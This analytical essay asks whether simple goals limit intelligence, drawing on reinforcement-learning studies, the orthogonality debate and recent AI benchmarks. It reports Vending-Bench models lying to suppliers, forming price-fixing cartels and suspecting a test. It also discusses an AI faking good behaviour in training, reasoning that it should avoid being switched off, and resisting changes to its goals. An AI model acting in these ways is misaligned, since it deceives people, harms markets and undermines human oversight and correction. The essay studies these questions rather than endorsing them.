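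Part of DreamerV3's advantage probably comes from how it learns its model. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by blocking different kinds of feedback from shaping the model. Performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what the agent saw, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. The agent can therefore learn about trees, caves and water during the many times it earns no reward.

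A model built for value equivalence keeps only what its goal requires, while DreamerV3 learns about much of what it sees, whether or not it leads to reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. If an agent learns mainly by prediction, it can learn a broad model of its world even when its goal is simple. The goal still has some influence on what the agent learns, because it affects where the agent goes and so what it sees.

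Researchers have also found ways to reduce the need for rewards during play. Hafner and colleagues report that an earlier program, VPT, first learned to imitate recordings of people playing and then improved by reinforcement learning. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which had to learn the diamond task entirely from a fixed set of recordings. Its designers labelled successes at the intermediate tasks and drew half the training sequences from parts of the recordings where a player completed one of those tasks. Both methods keep the distant goal and provide more information about how to reach it.

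The critics are therefore right that some objectives train agents much better than others, but the intermediate rewards may be needed only during learning. They help an agent that can't yet plan far enough ahead, as the extra motives helped the simulated bird in its corridors. Once an agent has a good model, a programmer could in principle remove every reward except the one for diamonds and have the agent plan again. The agent would have a simpler goal and the same knowledge, though it might stop learning things that no longer helped. The Minecraft results come from agents that were still learning, so they provide almost no evidence about changing the goal of an agent that can already plan well.

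### Several needs in one agent

Having several needs might help an agent learn, because it has to visit a different part of its world to meet each one. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to keep four internal levels close to a target of 5. These could stand for needs such as food, water and warmth. Each level fell steadily, and the agent could raise it by going to a particular corner of a grid.

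The study compared two designs. One used a single network and a single reward, based on how far the agent had reduced its combined distance from the four targets. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for managing one level. At every step, each network scored the possible moves, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score. The two designs had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

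The agent with four networks learned faster and needed almost no help with exploration. Programmers often make a learning agent move at random for a while so that it discovers more of its world. The agent with one network did better the longer it moved at random, up to 10,000 steps. With only one random step, the agent with four networks matched or beat the best single-network agents.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each of the four networks learns from the exploration the others cause. For example, when the network responsible for water sends the agent to one corner, the network responsible for food learns what is there. Halfway through training, they also fixed one of the levels at 20, far outside its usual range. The agent with four networks continued to manage its other three needs, while the agent with one network was badly disrupted and didn't clearly recover.

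*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a larger follow-up, reports similar advantages in a variety of environments. Agents with a separate module for each need explored without being instructed to and coped better with changing environments. They also still performed well as the number of needs increased.

Both designs had the same needs in the same worlds and differed only in whether they combined the rewards before or after learning, so the comparison is about how to organize an agent with several goals, not whether complex goals make agents more capable. If anything, the result counts against the idea that simple goals hinder learning, since each of the successful networks handled only one need.

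The explanation suggests how additional needs could matter. An agent that needed only water could settle in one corner and learn almost nothing about the other three, while an agent with four needs would have to visit them all. The goal would then affect intelligence through the agent's experience, even though both agents lived in the same world. To test this, researchers would have to train agents with one, two and four needs on the same grid, then give them all an unfamiliar problem. They should also include an agent with one need that had to visit every corner anyway. If it did as well as the agent with four needs, the benefit would come from visiting the corners rather than from having more needs.

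### Worlds and games varied together

DeepMind's XLand is a much larger attempt to train agents through variety. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a vast collection of 3D tasks, each combining a computer-generated world with a game for one or more players. DeepMind trained several generations of agents, and each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous generation.

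The agents developed fairly broad abilities. They failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks they had not met in training, and people couldn't solve those either. This is good evidence that varied training without human demonstrations can produce an agent that copes with unfamiliar tasks.

The overall result is much weaker evidence about goals, because the games, which set the agents' goals, varied together with the worlds in which the agents pursued them. The agents could have learned to adapt from meeting many goals or from meeting many landscapes, and the result fits either explanation. Other players add a further difficulty, since they are part of an agent's environment and become harder to deal with as they improve.

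To separate the two, an experimenter would train four groups of agents for the same number of steps.

| | One world | Many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| One game | Neither varies | Only the environment varies |
| Many games | Only the goal varies | Both vary |

Comparing the two groups in the left-hand column would show the effect of varying the goal in a fixed world. Comparing the two in the right-hand column would show whether that effect is larger or smaller when the world varies too. None of the main results from Minecraft, the studies of agents with several needs, or XLand includes both comparisons. The Minecraft comparison varied the learning program, the studies of agents with several needs varied how the agents combined their rewards, and XLand varied games and worlds at once.

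The choice of test could still bias the result. Agents that have practised many games have also practised being given a new one, so they would have an advantage in any test that used an unfamiliar game. An agent trained on a single goal might do badly because winning the new game isn't its goal, or because it can't interpret the instruction, even if it understands its world well.

Animal researchers deal with this problem by rewarding an unfamiliar task with something the animal already wants. A lizard has no interest in opening boxes, but it will try to remove a lid to reach a mealworm. Experimenters could test agents the same way, for example by putting diamonds in a chest that opens only when the agent wins a simple board game. They could give this task both to agents trained only to collect diamonds and to agents trained with many goals in the same world, as long as the second group also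 valued diamonds. If both groups learned the board game equally quickly, having only one goal would not have made the first group worse at learning it.

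## What follows for designed AI with a narrow goal in a complex world

In nature, simple goals and simple niches usually occur together, but an AI developer can choose a system's task and its training world separately. Designed AI could therefore provide examples of agents with simple goals in complex environments, which are rare in the evidence from animals. People arguing about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips have such an agent in mind, and they often conflate four claims about it. The table shows how the pattern in animals and toy agents bears on each claim.

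| Claim about an AI with a narrow goal | Evidence that would count against it | What animals and toy agents provide |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | A proof or law that rules it out | Nothing, since no survey can rule out an untried design |
| Its goal adds no difficulty of its own | Agents with simple goals doing worse than others after the same training in the same world | A few experiments, none with all the comparisons needed |
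| Developers are likely to build it | Its absence among many agents that arose in a similar way | A count of agents that mostly arose in other ways |
| Its goal would last as it became more capable | Agents whose goals changed as their own abilities grew | Mostly comparisons between different agents |

The claim about difficulty is Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The Minecraft results give reason to doubt that the strong form makes narrow goals easy to train, although the difficulty there may affect only the training and not the finished agent. It is also currently hard to give a large neural network any chosen goal, and there is no obvious reason a short goal should be harder to instil than a long one.

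### Goals that seem to need no intelligence

Ben Goertzel, who researches general machine intelligence, thinks that arguments about possibility miss the point. In 2012 he answered Bostrom with his Interdependency Thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". Each level of intelligence would then make some goals much more probable than others. Goertzel doubted, for example, that a superintelligence would ever want to cover the cosmos in Mickey Mouse figures.

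Goertzel also rejected Bostrom's suggestion that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. He objected that Bostrom had given no evidence for this. He also argued that calculating pi is a simple operation that may not need superintelligence, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to have it as a goal. If someone did build such a machine and connect it to the real world, he expected its original goal to give way to a less idiotic one.

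The remark about pi is true of computing a fixed number of digits, but not of every goal that involves computing pi. A laptop can print the first thousand digits in well under a second, and extra intelligence would add nothing. But a machine whose goal is to compute as many digits as possible could use any amount of intelligence, as could one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

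Goertzel's remark works better as a prediction about developers. Someone who wants digits of pi will use a cheap program rather than train a superintelligence, just as someone who wants a warm room buys a thermostat. If developers pay for intelligence only when a task seems to need it, designed machines with simple goals will tend to have low intelligence, even if a simple goal doesn't limit what a machine could learn. A survey of thermostats, calculators and chess programs would therefore show a strong correlation between simple goals and low intelligence, but it would mostly be evidence about how engineers spend money.

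So nobody is likely to build a superintelligence with a trivial goal on purpose, but a developer might get one by accident after training a system for something broad and useful in a complex environment. Natural selection optimized for reproductive fitness, but humans came to want food, company and to prove theorems. A goal acquired this way could be simple or complex. Paramecia and game-playing programs are little evidence of which it would be, because neither went through that kind of training.

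One answer to Goertzel is that nobody knows which goals tend to accompany very great ability, so anyone who claims that such ability makes silly goals unlikely has to show it. That is fair, but anyone who claims that silly goals are likely has to show that too. Goertzel (2015) complained that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that terrible outcomes are possible, then often discuss those outcomes as if they were probable.

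Goertzel also objected that the two writers think of intelligent systems as maximizing a reward, and so mistake the dangers of one design for those of AI in general. He contrasted this with an account by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which intelligence develops by organizing itself in close contact with a changing environment. Such an agent might never have a fixed final goal. The account seems to fit a growing child better than a system a company trains towards a score, although that training may not make the score the system's goal.

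### How a short goal can involve a large environment

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains why an agent with an odd goal might still need to understand much of its world. He argues that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping their present goals, improving their thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

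Suppose a machine's goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It computes a trillion a day, and at the end of each day there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off for good. On average it will run for 100 days and produce 100 trillion digits. Calculating 10 per cent faster would raise this to 110 trillion, while cutting the daily risk to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 1,000 trillion. The machine would therefore gain far more from understanding the people around it than from better arithmetic, although its goal doesn't mention people. It would also have reason to learn about power stations, chip factories and any rival competing for the same electricity.

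The goal is still short to state, but its effective environment is large. In the house with ten features, an agent whose goal was to have the lamp lit had to track one feature or all ten, depending on the wiring. If a machine's goal is to get ever more of something, much of the economy affects how much it can get.

The effective environment is much smaller if the goal is quickly satisfied. A machine whose goal is to compute only the first thousand digits can finish before anyone switches it off. A short horizon has a similar effect. If only the digits computed today counted toward the machine's goal, the risk of being switched off tonight wouldn't matter. A machine that can only print digits can't act on knowledge of power stations, so that knowledge is useless to it however many digits its goal requires.

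Most familiar agents with simple goals lack an open-ended goal, a long horizon or many ways to act. A paramecium is soon satisfied and has few ways to act on its surroundings. A program that plays a toy game may have an open-ended reward, but each game ends quickly and nothing outside it affects the score. These agents therefore provide little evidence about an agent that has all three.

Goertzel accepted that some means would help with many goals, but denied that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. He thought that conclusion assumed a process like natural selection, whereas engineers might design an agent carefully or create one in a way nobody has yet imagined. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an AI safety research institute, replied that an intelligent system works out plans instead of following fixed rules, so it would find useful means without selection.

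Muehlhauser's reply is convincing for an agent that plans over long periods towards an open-ended goal, but it doesn't show that developers will build such agents. A demanding goal makes intelligence useful to an agent without making the agent intelligent. The pi machine would benefit from understanding chip factories, but it might have no way to learn about them.

### Capable systems with narrow tasks

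Several recent AI systems are highly capable at tasks that take only a line or two to state. One is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025. It searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. During training it lost one point for each step, so it scored best by finding short proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved.

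AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The system then practised on about 80 million problems. It can only prove or disprove mathematical statements, so it is highly skilled but not very intelligent. Its narrowness may have little to do with its simple reward, since it never practised anything else.

DeepSeek-R1 came from adding a simple reward to a model that already had much broader training. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers in a required format, without showing it how to reason. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16 to 78 per cent, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. But DeepSeek started with a language model that had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text. Without that pretraining, the model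 would hardly ever have produced a correct answer to reward.

The most impressive recent example also comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October, with a new auxiliary differential equation as the key step, and produced a Lean version the next day.

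Proving a given conjecture is a task that is short to state and is completed by a single proof, but it can take an enormous amount of thought. A system that succeeds at this task may not have been built for it. When a model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026, OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem in particular.

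Running a business is a better test of a short goal in a messy world. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI agent research company Andon Labs, a language model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The model is told to maximize its bank balance, and only that balance counts towards its score. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email and notice when they cheat. It must also handle late deliveries, refund demands, and changes in weather and season. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

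By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest balance, $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Other models with the same instructions did far worse. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 managed only $35. The goal and the simulated world stayed the same, so the gain must have come from differences between the models.

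Some models used methods that nobody had asked for, as instrumental convergence would predict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than either.

Andon Labs also ran a competitive version, in which several models manage machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It may sometimes have judged that a cartel wouldn't pay, but it may also have had standards that its instructions didn't mention. A system's behaviour can therefore depend on more than its assigned task.

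Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models, came only twelfth, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recalled the paper about the test and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as tricks. Its small orders didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, a model that suspects a test may be responding to the testers as well as to the market, so its balance is an imperfect measure of its business skill.

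The same short goal can be harder to achieve outside a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own businesses and compete to make a profit in the real world. Several of the businesses were losing money in early December 2026, including one selling funeral programmes that had lost $503 after two sales.

All these systems show that a short task doesn't prevent high ability, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent with only one final goal. A language model that can prove a theorem and draft a wedding speech probably doesn't have proving the theorem as its final goal. Much of its ability also comes from text that people wrote for many different purposes. A defender of the link between simple goals and low intelligence could reasonably ask for a system that learned from one goal in one complex world without such text, but none of these systems learned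 that way.

### Whether intelligence makes goals simpler

Even if nobody builds an AI with a simple goal, an AI that starts with a complicated mix of goals might end up with a simple one. In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument for this, reconstructing some of Yudkowsky's ideas without claiming to endorse the result.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence involves finding patterns, which let a mind replace many facts with a few. For example, a physicist who knows the law of gravity doesn't have to memorize where each planet will be every night. If a similar pressure applies to goals, an agent's goals should get simpler as it becomes more intelligent.

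Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are those that an agent can score by adding up separate parts, and that apply over a very wide area. "As many paperclips as possible" fits because each paperclip counts by itself. In a well-arranged room, by contrast, the best place for the lamp depends on where the chair is. Limiting the paperclips to one room would complicate the goal, since the agent would have to know exactly what counted as a room. The argument therefore leads to an AI that fills the universe with copies of some small pattern, which Ngo, like Yudkowsky, calls squiggles.

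Training might not prevent this, even though developers would penalize an AI for making squiggles. An AI that understood it was in training might behave well to gain people's trust. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its ultimate goal, so any pressure in training towards simpler internal structure could simplify that goal without visibly changing the behaviour.

One critic answered Ngo that goals seem to become more complex as intelligence increases, from the paramecium to the dog to the mathematician. But this is the same confounded pattern, since a dog's surroundings could also explain its additional goals. Someone who rejects the pattern as evidence that simple goals limit intelligence can't consistently treat it as strong evidence that intelligence makes goals more complex.

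The critic also compared different species, whereas Ngo's argument is about a single agent that becomes more intelligent. To test it, an experimenter would have to raise an agent's ability, keep its environment the same and see what happened to its goals. The simulated birds in the corridors come a little closer to this, since their world stayed the same as they planned further ahead, and the best planners needed only hunger. But the experimenters chose each bird's reward, so the results show that a simple goal can be enough for a good planner but don't show whether a good planner will simplify its own goals.

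Another objection concerns the meaning of "simple". Suppose a program's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10, and the program then learns the concept of an even number. It can now represent its goal more briefly, but it will still accept the same numbers.

Ngo replies that some goals can't survive a change in understanding so easily. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth, then learns that the Earth is round, could keep this goal only by maintaining an elaborate picture of a flat Earth. They would more naturally adopt a new goal, such as reaching the poles or going into space. The two examples are compatible, because the concept of an even number only summarizes the program's old list, while the edge of the Earth never existed. Pressure to simplify is therefore most likely to change goals that depend on mistaken or vague ideas.

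Ngo himself doubts that intelligence compresses everything. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers what each animal eats, because working it out again would take too long. The theory organizes the ranger's knowledge without reducing it. Ngo therefore makes a weaker claim, that intelligence favours better organization. He thinks this would still affect goals, since an agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to resolve the conflicts would struggle to act coherently.

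An AI might also resist having its goals simplified, even if this made it less capable. As Bostrom argues, its future self would do less to achieve its current goals if those goals changed. Animals are a poor guide to how strong this resistance would be, since they can't inspect their drives and decide whether to rewrite them.

A worthless goal needn't be simple. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's argument thought an uncontrolled superintelligence had about a one in four chance of spending most of its resources on tiny squiggles, though this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The same participant wouldn't have been shocked if its goals were far more complicated than human ones. An AI whose goal was to build giant mechanical clocks, or 16 kinds of useless object, could be as dangerous as one whose goal was to make only paperclips.

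### Competition between agents

Ngo's argument makes narrow goals look like the natural result of greater intelligence, but in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* they look like a handicap. Its author, who writes as lumpenspace, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But lumpenspace doubts that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would stay devoted to a trivial goal it happened to acquire in training.

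The main reason is that such devotion would take effort. A paperclip is a human-scale idea, so an AI with a much deeper understanding of physics would have to keep working out which arrangements of matter still counted as paperclips. It would also have to resist changes to its own motives that might make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have this burden, so lumpenspace expects it to have an advantage in a rich environment.

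Even a slight burden could matter in a long contest. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the burden makes the narrow agent's yearly growth factor 1 per cent smaller than its rival's. After 100 years, the narrow agent will have about 37 per cent as much as its rival. But if it starts with twice the rival's resources, it will stay ahead for about 69 years, which might be long enough to eliminate the rival.

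Lumpenspace doesn't estimate the size of the burden, and it could be close to zero. An AI that wanted paperclips could concentrate on science and computing power for a century and leave the exact definition of a paperclip until later. Lumpenspace grants that it could pursue these as means, but replies that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up as its understanding changes. Valuing intelligence for its own sake could be a handicap too. An agent that kept improving its mind when it needed to defend itself might lose to one that treated intelligence purely as a tool.

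Lumpenspace's evidence that goals broaden comes partly from people, whose inherited urges to explore and gain status have led to rockets, abstract mathematics and lives devoted to chess. But human brains have changed far less than human surroundings since the Stone Age, and nobody could want to launch a rocket before the idea of a rocket existed. The environment may therefore be a confounder here too, since the broader goals may be due to culture and technology rather than to greater intelligence.

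One commenter on the essay objected that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their environments. If small programs could reproduce with few resources and copy useful tricks from their competitors, huge numbers of them might defeat a few brilliant agents. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is plausible for a contest between people and ants, but it implies that the advantage of intelligence depends on the contest. In a stable niche, selection could keep favouring simple agents with simple goals.

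Lock-in is a more serious problem for the argument, as lumpenspace recognizes. An AI with a trivial goal might grow fast enough to disable every rival, leaving no competition to penalize its narrowness. Lumpenspace answers that the AI would still have to repair itself, watch for unfamiliar threats and police its descendants, all of which take intelligence. But this doesn't show that the AI would come to value intelligence as an end. Selection might start again if its descendants competed with one another, though the AI would have a strong reason to prevent that.

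The argument from selection also applies more directly to animals than to designed AI. Every animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, but a developer can protect a single system from rivals and maintain it for as long as it is useful. Competition between developers favours systems that people want to use, which might lead to quite different goals from competition for survival.

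Lumpenspace says it would count against the argument if models kept their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, if self-modifying systems protected the goals they started with, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat those that seek intelligence in complex environments. Experiments on the first two would follow the same system over time, which comparisons between paramecia, dogs and people can't do.

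### Goals that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without fully determining them. Taylor rejects both the idea that goals are basically independent of intelligence and the idea that all agents would end up with the same goals if they became intelligent enough.

One of Taylor's reasons is that agents understand their goals in terms of what they think exists. Paperclips seem a fairly natural goal for an agent of roughly human intelligence, but an awkward one for an agent that thinks in terms of a much deeper physics. Such a change would affect the goal of computing digits of pi less, since the digits don't depend on physics, although the agent would still have to decide what counted as having computed them.

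Taylor also argues that it can be impossible to separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. Suppose Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and would enjoy a prize equally in either. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but would enjoy any prize twice as much in sunshine. Both are indifferent between a prize they get only if it rains and the same prize only if the sun shines. Ann's expected enjoyment is ½ × 1 for each prize, while Ben's is ⅔ × 1 for the rain prize and ⅓ × 2 for the sunshine prize. No series of bets on the weather would reveal which of them had which beliefs.

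If the same behaviour fits several combinations of beliefs and values, we can't assume that intelligence improves an agent's beliefs and leaves its values unchanged. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the argument that consistent preferences take a lot of computation. A developer who could examine an AI's internal workings might be able to separate its beliefs from its values even if an outside observer couldn't.

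Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees from completely aligned, where 90 degrees would mean independence, but admits that it is unclear what this number would measure. Even if intelligence strongly influenced goals, it wouldn't have to make a narrow goal broader. An AI that wanted paperclips might learn better physics and come to want some kind of crystal instead, which could be just as simple a goal.

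An experimenter could look for such changes by training an agent to pursue a target in a world with simplified physics, then teaching it more accurate physics in which several things could correspond to the old target. If agents of different ability were taught the same physics in the same world and then pursued different targets, that would be evidence that intelligence itself affects goals.
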